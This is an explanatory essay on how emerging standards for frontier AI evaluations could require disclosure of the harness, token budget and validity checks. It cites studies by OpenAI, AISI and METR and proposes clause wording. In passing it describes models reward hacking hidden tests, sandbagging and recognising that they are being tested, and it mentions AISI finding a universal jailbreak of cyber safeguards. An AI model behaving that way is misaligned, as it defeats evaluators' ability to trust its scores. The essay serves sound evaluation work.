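# Standards for frontier AI evaluation: will they require disclosure of the test setup and checks on validity?

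## What an evaluation standard is and what it could require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model evaluation tests what such a model can do, or how well the protections around it hold up against misuse. Developers run evaluations on their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024; GPAI means general-purpose AI) describes how Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI have based their safety policies on evaluations, so that a high enough score on a dangerous ability calls for stronger safeguards.

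Governments, standards bodies and developers are now writing the first standards for how to carry out and report these tests. An evaluator can follow such a standard exactly and report the score accurately, yet still mislead readers about the model because the test set-up was poor or the model earned its score by a shortcut. To prevent this, a standard would have to require evaluators to disclose the set-up and check what the score means.

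### From task to score

The simplest evaluation resembles a written exam. The evaluator collects tasks, sends each one to the model as a prompt, records the reply and marks it by a fixed rule. The score is the share of tasks solved.

Current models also work as agents, which take many steps, use tools and react to what they find. A language model by itself only produces text, so testing an agent requires software that turns the text into actions, called the harness or, in some sources, scaffolding. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines the harness to include prompts, tools, interfaces, control logic, memory and retries. In a typical run, the harness sends the model a task description and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the record of the run and sends the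 record back. This loop continues until the model indicates that the task is finished or the run reaches its budget, which is the evaluator's limit on tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), turns, attempts, time and money. The evaluator then scores the outcome.

Suppose the task is to repair a fault in a large program, and the repaired program has to pass a set of hidden tests. In a bare harness, the model gets only a command line. After dozens of steps, the record outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, so the harness drops the oldest part, including everything the model had worked out about where the fault lies. The model then repeats its searches until the budget runs out. A better harness condenses the older steps into a summary and retries commands that fail because of a temporary network error. In that harness, the same model finds the fault and passes the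 tests. An evaluator using the bare harness would therefore report a failure and one using the better harness would report a success, and both reports would be accurate.

The example is invented, but OpenAI describes the same effect in its own tests. The token budget can matter as much. The UK's AI Security Institute saw performance in a simulated cyberattack rise by up to 59% when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million. A score describes how a model performed in a particular harness with a particular budget. It becomes evidence about the model only when it is tied to a claim, which is the statement the evaluator wants the evaluation to support.

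A score can also be misleading even when the test is set up well. The model in the example might find the hidden tests and write code that passes them without repairing the fault (reward hacking). Its training data might have included the fault and its repair, or it might look them up during the run (contamination). It might refuse the task, or do badly on purpose (sandbagging), perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A validity check is a search for problems like these.

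### Guidance, standards and law

People use the word "standard" for texts that differ widely in how binding they are. The least binding is guidance, a published document that recommends practices nobody has to follow. One example is AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark testing. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited both comments on the draft and its "voluntary adoption".

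A consensus standard comes from a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and is distinguished by the procedure used to develop it. The US government's policy, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (Circular A-119), lists five features of that procedure: openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, a route of appeal, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The resulting standard is voluntary, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard in part as a technical specification with which "compliance is not compulsory".

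A harmonised standard is a European standard written to support a particular EU law. The European Commission requests it, and one of three recognised bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes it. These standards appeal to companies because they can provide a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a product that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the law, and the authorities must prove otherwise. The standards specialist Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Companies often assume that it comes with the standard itself, but until the citation, the standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that is blank or wrong.

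This route takes years. CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021, and in October 2025 they were still adopting exceptional measures, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed drafts, to have standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The technology is part of the trouble. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points to its stochastic behaviour, meaning that the same input can give different outputs, and its dependence on data. The drafts cover what EU law calls high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Commission has put off technical standards while it tries out a voluntary code of practice, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

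Laws are binding in themselves, but their requirements tend to be general. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the legal category closest to frontier models, must evaluate them according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the article names no protocol. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Those that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Much of what the duty requires in practice therefore depends on documents with less legal authority than the Act.

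### How a voluntary text comes to bind

In a standard, the verb determines whether a provision is a requirement. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An organisation can still claim to conform to the standard if it ignores a "should", but not if it ignores an applicable "shall". The rules keep "must" for obligations that arise outside the document, so a drafter who wants to require evaluators to disclose the harness needs to write "shall" rather than "must".

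Even a "shall" binds only companies that claim to conform to the standard, and a company can choose not to make that claim. Making the standard mandatory takes something outside it, such as a regulation or a contract. Under Circular A-119, US agencies have to prefer voluntary consensus standards to the government's own, unless that would be illegal or impractical. They can adopt a standard in whole, in part or by reference, in both regulations and purchasing. Purchasing contracts can also make guidance binding. For example, a clause in US defence contracts requires contractors' information systems to follow a NIST security publication, SP 800-171, normally in the version in force when the government invites bids. The publication does not bind companies that sell nothing to the government. Private contracts can also make a standard or guidance binding, for instance between a developer and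 the firm it hires to test a model.

A standard can create obligations that nobody planned. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing for KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, warn that judges or contract partners may decide that a company knew the non-binding content of a standard and should have followed it. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out.

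None of these routes strengthens the standard's wording. Recommendations remain recommendations when a regulation incorporates them. Anyone judging a draft therefore needs to check both whether its verbs require or only recommend a practice and whether an outside obligation makes people follow the standard, since neither mandatory wording nor an outside obligation achieves much alone.

### What OpenAI asked for

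OpenAI published its playbook on 29 May 2026 and stated that it meant the recommendations to inform emerging national and international standards. Those standards, in OpenAI's view, should require enough detail for decision makers to understand which claim an evaluation supports, what system the evaluators tested, how they obtained the result and how they checked it. For frontier systems on tasks that call for an agent, it wants reports to include six items:

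1. The claim: whether the evaluation compares systems, estimates the upper limit of a capability or tests safeguards.
2. The evaluation content: enough about the tasks to show which skills, behaviours or failures they test.
3. The tested system: the model, its reasoning setting, its access to tools, the harness and the safeguards.
4. The budget: turns, tokens, attempts and retries, elapsed time, the cost of running the model and, where it applies, the expected cost per successful solution.
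5. The elicitation methods, elicitation being the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give: which harness choices produced the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim.
6. The validity checks: how the assessors looked for reward hacking, evaluation awareness, contamination, refusals, sandbagging and similar behaviour, and how confirmed cases affected the scoring or its interpretation.

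OpenAI argues that a standard that doesn't cover harness choices and validity checks makes two errors more likely. A weak harness makes a model look less capable than it is, and a weak attack makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. Both errors matter for safety because they make the model seem safer than it is.

A standard that copied the list as it stands would have some gaps. The list covers only evaluations by third parties, so a developer's tests of its own models fall outside it. It also leaves out claims about misalignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, which OpenAI says in a footnote need more work. The sixth item names only behaviours of the model and omits faulty tasks, although earlier in the same post OpenAI treats "broken problems", such as tasks with missing files or wrong answer keys, as a standard risk to validity.

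The largest gap is that evaluators would have to disclose all these details only "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exception is hard to avoid, since a full account of the harness that defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers, and published tasks can end up in training data. But OpenAI does not say which concerns qualify or who decides, and a developer with an embarrassing result would have an incentive to interpret the exception broadly.

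OpenAI is an interested party. Third parties test its products, and it asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. But researchers at RAND and the European think tank Interface had made much the same core request in November 2024, so it does not depend on OpenAI's interest. Paskov and colleagues wanted evaluations to have internal validity (the result is true of the test setting and not an artefact of the method), external validity (the result holds outside that setting), reproducibility, and portability (other institutions can run the same test). They treated construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, as part of external validity. Under their proposal, developers would have had to document their elicitation procedures, the scaffolding and tools available to the model, and even the working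 hours their staff spent on the evaluation.

Unlike OpenAI, they also proposed an institution, a taskforce of independent experts inside one of the bodies that the AI Act created. It would keep the standards up to date, vet outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of evaluations before and after a model's release. The working paper acknowledges that this could backfire. Extra procedure might keep new evaluators out of a field short of talent, and simply having standards might create a false sense of security, especially since it would be hard to tell whether they worked.

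### Substance and procedure

That second danger depends on the kind of requirement a standard contains. An evaluator can meet a procedural requirement by having a document or a process, whatever its quality. A substantive requirement is one that a misleading evaluation would fail. "The evaluator shall document its elicitation procedure" is procedural, because a single line recording one attempt with a bare harness satisfies it. A clause built on one of OpenAI's recommendations would be substantive: "Where performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the evaluator shall report the score as a lower bound." An evaluator who presented such a score as the model's limit would break that clause, and a reader with the data could show it.

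Disclosure requirements fall somewhere in between. A report that honestly describes a weak test harness passes, so protection depends entirely on readers noticing the weakness. The ISO/IEC drafting rules address a related problem. Under those rules, when an item is too complex for exhaustive performance requirements to be practical, it is preferable for the supplier to provide a list of performance data, but this is not acceptable for health and safety requirements. A standard that requires suppliers to state values must also specify how to measure them. It is debatable whether a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks is a health and safety matter in ISO's sense, but the same reasoning applies, because publishing figures and leaving the rest to the reader is not enough where the danger is serious.

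Five questions follow for any text that sets out to govern frontier evaluations.

1. Must the report state the claim? Without one, nobody can say whether the harness was suitable.
2. Must it disclose the harness and the budget? A general duty to describe "methodology" leaves the evaluator free to omit both.
3. Must evaluators run named validity checks and report the effect on the score? An instruction to "consider" validity would not count, and neither would a check whose findings never reach the reader.
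4. Does someone independent check? Conformity assessment, the procedure by which someone establishes that a standard has been met, does not guarantee this. Circular A-119 counts a supplier's own declaration as one form of it, alongside testing, inspection and certification.
5. Does anything follow from failure? The consequence might be a fine, a lost contract, a delayed release or just the loss of the right to claim conformity.

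OpenAI's proposal, if a standards body adopted it with "shall" in place of "should", would do well on the first three, apart from the open-ended exception, but it does not address the last two. The 2024 taskforce proposal has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. On validity, it is less specific about agents, and of the hazards on OpenAI's list, it calls for evidence only on contamination. However, it provides for auditors within a legal system where the Commission's AI Office can demand safety measures, have a model taken off the market or impose fines.

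## Matching the harness to the claim

A standard first needs a clause that ties the harness to the claim. It could read: "Before testing, the evaluator shall record the claim that the evaluation is to support. The report shall explain why the harness and the budget suit that claim." Recording the claim first matters because an evaluator who chooses it after seeing the score can pick one that fits. For instance, if a hurried attempt to find a model's limits produces a disappointing score, the evaluator could present the test as a "comparison under equal conditions" instead.

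The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* also advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. But this guidance, from a group of government AI institutes and offices, does not cover tests of agents or safeguards, where the choice of harness matters most.

### What each kind of claim calls for

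A claim about greatest capability concerns what a model can do when the evaluator tries hard to bring it out. For such claims, OpenAI recommends the strongest credible set-up, meaning the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. A genuine success in any harness proves that the model can do the task, while a failure proves only that it failed in that harness. A weak harness therefore most undermines claims that a model *cannot* do something, which developers rely on when they release a model without extra safeguards.

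Elicitation can also overfit the harness to the test tasks. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompts until the model solves those tasks, the score will overstate how well the model would do on new ones. The Network advises evaluators to split the tasks into three sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that they don't look at until the final run.

When evaluators compare two models, any other difference between the tests makes it harder to tell which model does better. OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared harness or a set of harnesses that the evaluator chooses in advance. If each model runs in a harness tuned for it, the report should label the result as a comparison of two whole systems. The Network says evaluators should always mark answers the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings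 depends on their aim, since they learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

Some comparisons between models are used to judge safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry association of AI developers, describes "relative capability assessments". In one version, a developer concludes that a new model is acceptably safe because it consistently scores lower than an older model the developer already considers safe. Testing both models with the same harness is not enough to support that conclusion. If the harness suits the older model better, the new one looks weaker than it is, and the developer may skip more demanding tests.

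Whether safeguards hold depends on the attacker as well as the model, so the report has to say which attacker the evaluators had in mind. OpenAI argues that to show safeguards withstand expert misuse, testers should use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, including any custom harness it needs. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built such a harness to test the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many requests. A test with simpler prompts would have supported only the claim that the safeguards resist simple prompts. But a test with a budget far beyond the attacker's means exaggerates the danger.

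The model's configuration also depends on the claim. A safeguard test needs the protections switched on, as they will be for users. In a capability test, the same protections can cause refusals that hide what the model can do.

### What a larger budget changes

AISI measured a gain of up to 59% when it raised the token budget for its simulated cyberattacks, and according to OpenAI the gain had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied the effect more widely in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models on five benchmarks in one simple harness and added data from AISI's own cyber tests.

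One of the cyber tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Five models made five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Three of the models were still improving at the limit. The oldest had levelled off at a low level of performance and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, at a high one. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the whole attack on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would therefore have reported that none of them could complete the attack.

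Scores on other tests rise much less with a larger token budget. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although the researchers used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of clinical reasoning, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. A standard therefore cannot sensibly prescribe one token budget for every test, but it can require evaluators to report the score at several budgets and check whether it is still rising.

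"Still rising" needs a definition, and McFadyen and colleagues use one that a drafter could borrow. They take the gain between half the maximum budget and the full budget, and convert it to a gain per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{\text{score at full budget} - \text{score at half budget}}{\log_{10} 2}$$

If *g* is below one percentage point, they count the remaining growth as weak. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must then have added less than 0.3 points. This rule is strict, because on AISI's suite of 71 shorter cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, two late successes among the 355 attempts are enough to count as growth. All ten models that AISI tested on the suite were still rising at 50 million tokens, so a standard with this rule would turn many published scores into lower bounds. Even a flat curve does not prove that a model has reached its ceiling, because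 a time limit, a cap on turns or poor handling of long records can also flatten it.

The budget also covers repeated attempts, and the claim determines what feedback the harness may give the model between them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they did not. Such feedback can be realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker usually finds out whether an intrusion has worked. It is not realistic for hard factual questions, because the person asking has no way to tell the model whether its answer is correct.

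Even the apparent speed of progress depends on the token budget. AISI measures a cyber task's length by how long a human expert needs, and estimates the longest task a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. With the larger budget, the trend for models released over the past year is also about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours.

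### What a different harness changes

A single feature of the harness can change how well a model performs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction to keep the important content of a long run.

A change of the whole harness can have a much larger effect. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, ran many models on it in a standard harness called CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several of Anthropic's models in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The leaderboard's team validated the results and published them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025):

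| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

After the team corrected marking errors, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose further, to 95%. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 had scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.1. The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have begun to hinder stronger models. CORE-Bench doesn't measure dangerous skills, but a relative capability assessment with the same flaw would have passed the new model because it scored lower than the old one.

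METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, found no such jump for the same model. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent is expected to complete half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 ran in its developer's harness, Claude Code, and in ReAct, a very simple loop. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where helper agents propose and rate each action. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench therefore probably came at least as much from a poor fit with CORE-Agent as from any general superiority of Claude Code.

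METR also had to separate the effect of software from that of tasks when it changed both for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It moved from Vivaria, its in-house framework, to Inspect, an open-source one from AISI, and enlarged the task set from 170 to 228. When METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. To isolate the framework's effect, METR ran five models in both frameworks on the old tasks. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164, but the margins of error were wide. A task-by-task comparison showed a significant difference for only two of the five, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that the new infrastructure explained a relatively small share of the changes.

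Two studies from October 2026 tested many more pairings. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks, and added Codex and Claude Code with their makers' own models, for 66 configurations in all. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner harness, Claude solved 19 of the same tasks and GPT solved 38.

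The run records suggest why. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the run without any signal to the model. This happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT copes well in PI because it sets its own limits on most commands. OpenHands's weakness is that it stops a run after repeated identical errors. Of the 55 runs it stopped, 48 were by Kimi K3, which kept sending the same incomplete editing command.

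Some of the variation between harnesses is chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on software repairs and, unlike earlier studies, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. Given this much variation, Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be chance, and so could Opus 4.1's four-task deficit in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is much harder to explain that way.

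Liu and Han also found large effects, but only in particular pairings of harness and model. OpenCode, an open-source harness, trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model and beat one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. A single test therefore cannot show that a harness is neutral or that it is best for models in general.

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more, largely because they compare different sets of models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, in a statistical analysis of eight models and four harnesses, the range of the model effects was 5.2 times that of the harness effects. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider only long tasks and frontier models of comparable ability, and argue that the harness often matters more in those cases. They point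 out that the scores of six leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, span 4.9 points in one shared harness, while Opus 4.5 alone gains 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. Both findings can be true, because a good harness seldom makes a weak model strong but can easily change the ranking of models of similar ability, such as a new frontier model and its predecessor in many cases.

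### What one success costs

When a user can attempt a task repeatedly, the success rate is a poor measure of the danger. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a user needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, at an expected cost of *c*/*p*.

Suppose one set-up succeeds in 5% of attempts at $40 each, so the expected cost per success is $40 ÷ 0.05, or $800. Another succeeds in 50% of attempts at $2,000 each, so its expected cost per success is $4,000. An attacker who spends $1,800 on 45 attempts with the first has a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 50% for a single $2,000 attempt with the second. Readers who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the second set-up was the greater threat.

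The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can recognise a success, and that a failure has no consequence beyond the cost of the attempt. It also applies to one task at a time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average over such tasks does not show that further attempts help only with the last group. For a task that the model never solved, the evaluator can report what the attempts cost but cannot calculate a cost per success.

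The harness changes the cost as well as the score. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI at $4.66 per task, or about $7.70 per solved task. In DeepSeek's harness, it solved 52% at $19.94 per task, or about $38 per solved task. Based on figures from the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, Opus 4.5 cost about $2.50 per solved task in Claude Code and $8 to $9 in CORE-Agent. In both cases, the harness with the higher score was also cheaper, so a weak harness can make misuse look more expensive than it is and the model look less capable.

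### One common harness or the strongest for each model

Stating the claim resolves much of the disagreement about which harness to use. But evaluators can often afford only one set-up, and readers use the resulting figure for every purpose.

A common harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. It also prevents an evaluator from putting more effort into one model than another. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, when AISI tracks progress on its shorter cyber tasks, it holds models to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, even though the cap limits their success.

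Zhang and colleagues accept a common harness as one valid method but warn that any standard harness contains design choices that suit some models better than others. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay critical of METR's time horizons, argues that METR's harness misses the gains from Claude Code and Codex, and asks for both kinds of test. METR replied that it had tested both products. Its comparison supports using general harnesses for those models, but it cannot show that the next model will behave the same way.

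When models are compared, using one well-chosen harness for all of them seems to lower their results only slightly on average. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Choosing a harness for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and left the mean score almost unchanged. *When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that OpenCode suited all three of its main models about equally well. But a common harness can still put an individual model at a disadvantage if it does not suit that model. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in another harness, Goose.

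As a compromise, METR currently tries each model on a small development set, chooses a harness from a short list that includes ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and then runs a separate set of test tasks. Instead of a common harness, Zhang and colleagues suggest running every model in several and reporting how often the ranking reverses. A standard could turn this into a substantive requirement: "A comparison shall use at least two harnesses named before testing, and shall state a ranking only where it holds in each." This would at least double the cost of testing, so a drafter might reserve it for comparisons that support a decision about safety.

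When a score decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest harness available, even if the result can no longer be compared with those of other models. A malicious user needs only one pairing of model and harness that works and is free to look for it, so the average loss from a common harness is irrelevant to a claim about greatest capability.

OpenAI's recommendations raise a question of fairness. Besides requesting a Codex baseline for its own models, the company offers Codex as an example of a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. *CORE-Bench is solved* points out that developers can train their models to work well in their own harnesses. If Codex became the standard harness, rival models would start at a disadvantage, and OpenAI would control updates to the harness used to test them.

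The objection has little force against the baseline for OpenAI's own models. A harness that favours a model makes it look more capable, which works against the developer in a test for dangerous abilities. Many users will also use the model in Codex. OpenAI presents Codex as a minimum, and evaluators have good reason to go beyond it, because Codex did not give GPT-6 Astra its best score on any of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used.

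For comparisons between developers, OpenAI can reply that Codex is open source, so competitors can inspect it. The evidence on whether it favours OpenAI's models is mixed. On the general tasks in Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower in Codex than in five of the six other harnesses, and only two models, both from DeepSeek, got their best scores in Codex. On a smaller set of 26 tasks involving images and other media, two of the three GPT models did best in Codex, while Kimi K3 scored 28.1 there and 72.7 in another harness. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but a gap as wide as Kimi's would distort any ranking based on Codex alone. A standard can allow Codex and still guard against this by barring a developer's product from being the only harness in a comparison that includes that developer's models.

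## Writing the disclosure requirement

A reader can judge whether a harness suits a claim only if the report describes the harness. A drafter might try to secure this with one sentence: "The evaluator shall describe the evaluation methodology." Suppose a developer then publishes this account of a test (the example is invented):

> We tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks using 50 tasks written by security experts. The model worked as an agent in an industry-standard framework, with common security tools and generous limits. It solved 12% of the tasks, well below our threshold for concern.

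The account meets the clause because it describes a methodology. Some real reports disclose less. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers publish, lists one report that contains no quantitative results and mentions expert-designed tests "without giving details".

A testable clause has to name the facts it wants. It could read: "For each result, the report shall state:

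1. **Model version:** the exact version tested, and how it differs from the version on release.
2. **Reasoning setting:** the setting and the token limit behind it.
3. **Prompts:** the instructions given to the model, and how the software read its answers.
4. **Tools:** every tool available, and whether the model had network access.
5. **Control loop:** the name and release number of the harness, its rule for stopping, and any helper agents.
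6. **Memory:** how much text the model could see at once, and what the harness did with older text.
7. **Retries:** the number of attempts per task, the errors that triggered a retry, and how many runs failed for technical reasons.
8. **Budget:** the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, how the evaluator counted tokens, and how many runs reached a limit.
9. **Safeguards:** which protections were active, what the evaluator did to get round them, and how often the model refused.
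10. **Changes:** any difference in items 1 to 9 from an earlier test with which the report compares the result."

The invented account contains answers to none of the ten questions. Anyone can check this by looking for the answers, without knowing anything about cyberattacks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) followed the same principle in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills. They asked, for example, whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key, and rejected questions such as "Does it describe how the test was developed?"

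### What each field has to contain

Developers may test an earlier snapshot of a model than the one they release, and earlier snapshots are often less capable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want developers to report whether the two versions are identical. If a developer tested only the earlier one, its report should include an estimate of the difference.

Readers learn little from the name of a reasoning setting alone. In the tests for the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI did not publish the token budgets behind its settings. When a developer doesn't publish the budget, an outside evaluator can report only the setting's name, so the standard has to require the developer to disclose the number.

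Along with the prompts, the report needs to cover how the testing software reads the model's replies. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes a case in which LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on a multiple-choice exam with one group's software and 48.8 with another's. The gap came from differences in the prompt templates and in how each program picked the answer out of the model's text.

Tools, control loop and memory need separate entries because two harnesses can have the same budget and differ in everything else. Zhang and colleagues ran three models on 100 software repairs in three harnesses, all with a limit of 50 steps and 120 seconds per step. The simplest harness kept the full history of the run and did not retry failed tools. The most elaborate one limited the history to about 32,000 tokens by summarising old steps and retrieving relevant ones. It also retried failures, checked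 each step and could return to an earlier state. A report that gave only the tasks and the step limit would have described these two harnesses identically, but the models solved between 8.5 and 13 percentage points more tasks in the elaborate harness than in the simplest.

Their proposed "Harness Card" shows how much detail is enough. For tools, it covers which ones are available, the format of error messages, and whether the model sees each tool or the harness uses it in the background. For memory, it covers the limit on text, the method of summarising, and anything that persists between sessions. A compact card for the elaborate harness takes seven lines, while the specification needed to rebuild all three harnesses takes 25 rows. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar minimum and adds how often a human intervened, which matters for claims that an agent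 worked alone.

Evaluators should report the number of technical failures because they differ in how they score them. If 20 of 100 runs crash and the model succeeds in 40 of the other 80, the score is 50% when the evaluator drops the crashed runs and 40% when they count as failures. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found none that reported failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score. In 31 of the cases they scored, the software dropped failures without showing how many, and in 11 it included serious failures in the score without disclosing it.

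Even a token limit is ambiguous without a counting rule. Model providers store text that they have recently processed and charge less to read it again. OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, includes this stored text in its count of input tokens, while Anthropic lists it separately. According to Masters and colleagues, the two totals for the same request can differ by a factor of two. The discrepancy matters most for agents because the harness sends the growing record back to the model at every turn. Under STREAM, a report must state the budget to earn full credit but not to reach the minimum grade. A standard for agents should make the budget part of the minimum, because some scores depend strongly on it.

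Readers need results both with and without safeguards where possible, and either could be higher. McCaslin and colleagues found an OpenAI report in which a model did better on two chemical and biological tests with safeguards than without them, which suggests that removing the safeguards had damaged its performance. They also ask evaluators to report how much effort they put into getting past the safeguards, for instance in hours, because "we attempted jailbreaks" could mean an afternoon of work or six weeks.

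The last field deals with comparisons over time. Product harnesses such as Claude Code change from one release to the next. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, does not test inside them because nobody can reproduce a score once the product updates. Evaluators often have good reason to use a product harness, and they can limit the problem by recording the release number and keeping a copy where the licence allows it. A developer who reports that a new model scored no higher than the old one should also have to say whether the harness changed.

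### How much evaluators disclose today

Very few published results come with even a short version of this list. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and looked for the minimum settings needed to rerun each test. An ordinary benchmark requires only two: the maximum reply length and the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting.

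For tests of agents, Reuel and colleagues added fields for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. No agent result in the collection included the plan or the limits. Developers also disclosed less than third parties did. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic fields on average, compared with 16.6% for the third parties.

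Figures of exactly 0% and 100% probably reflect how the data were collected as well as what evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, files from testing software and community contributions, so a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report could count as missing. Their survey is strong evidence that the details are not reported alongside the score, but weaker evidence that nobody ever wrote them down.

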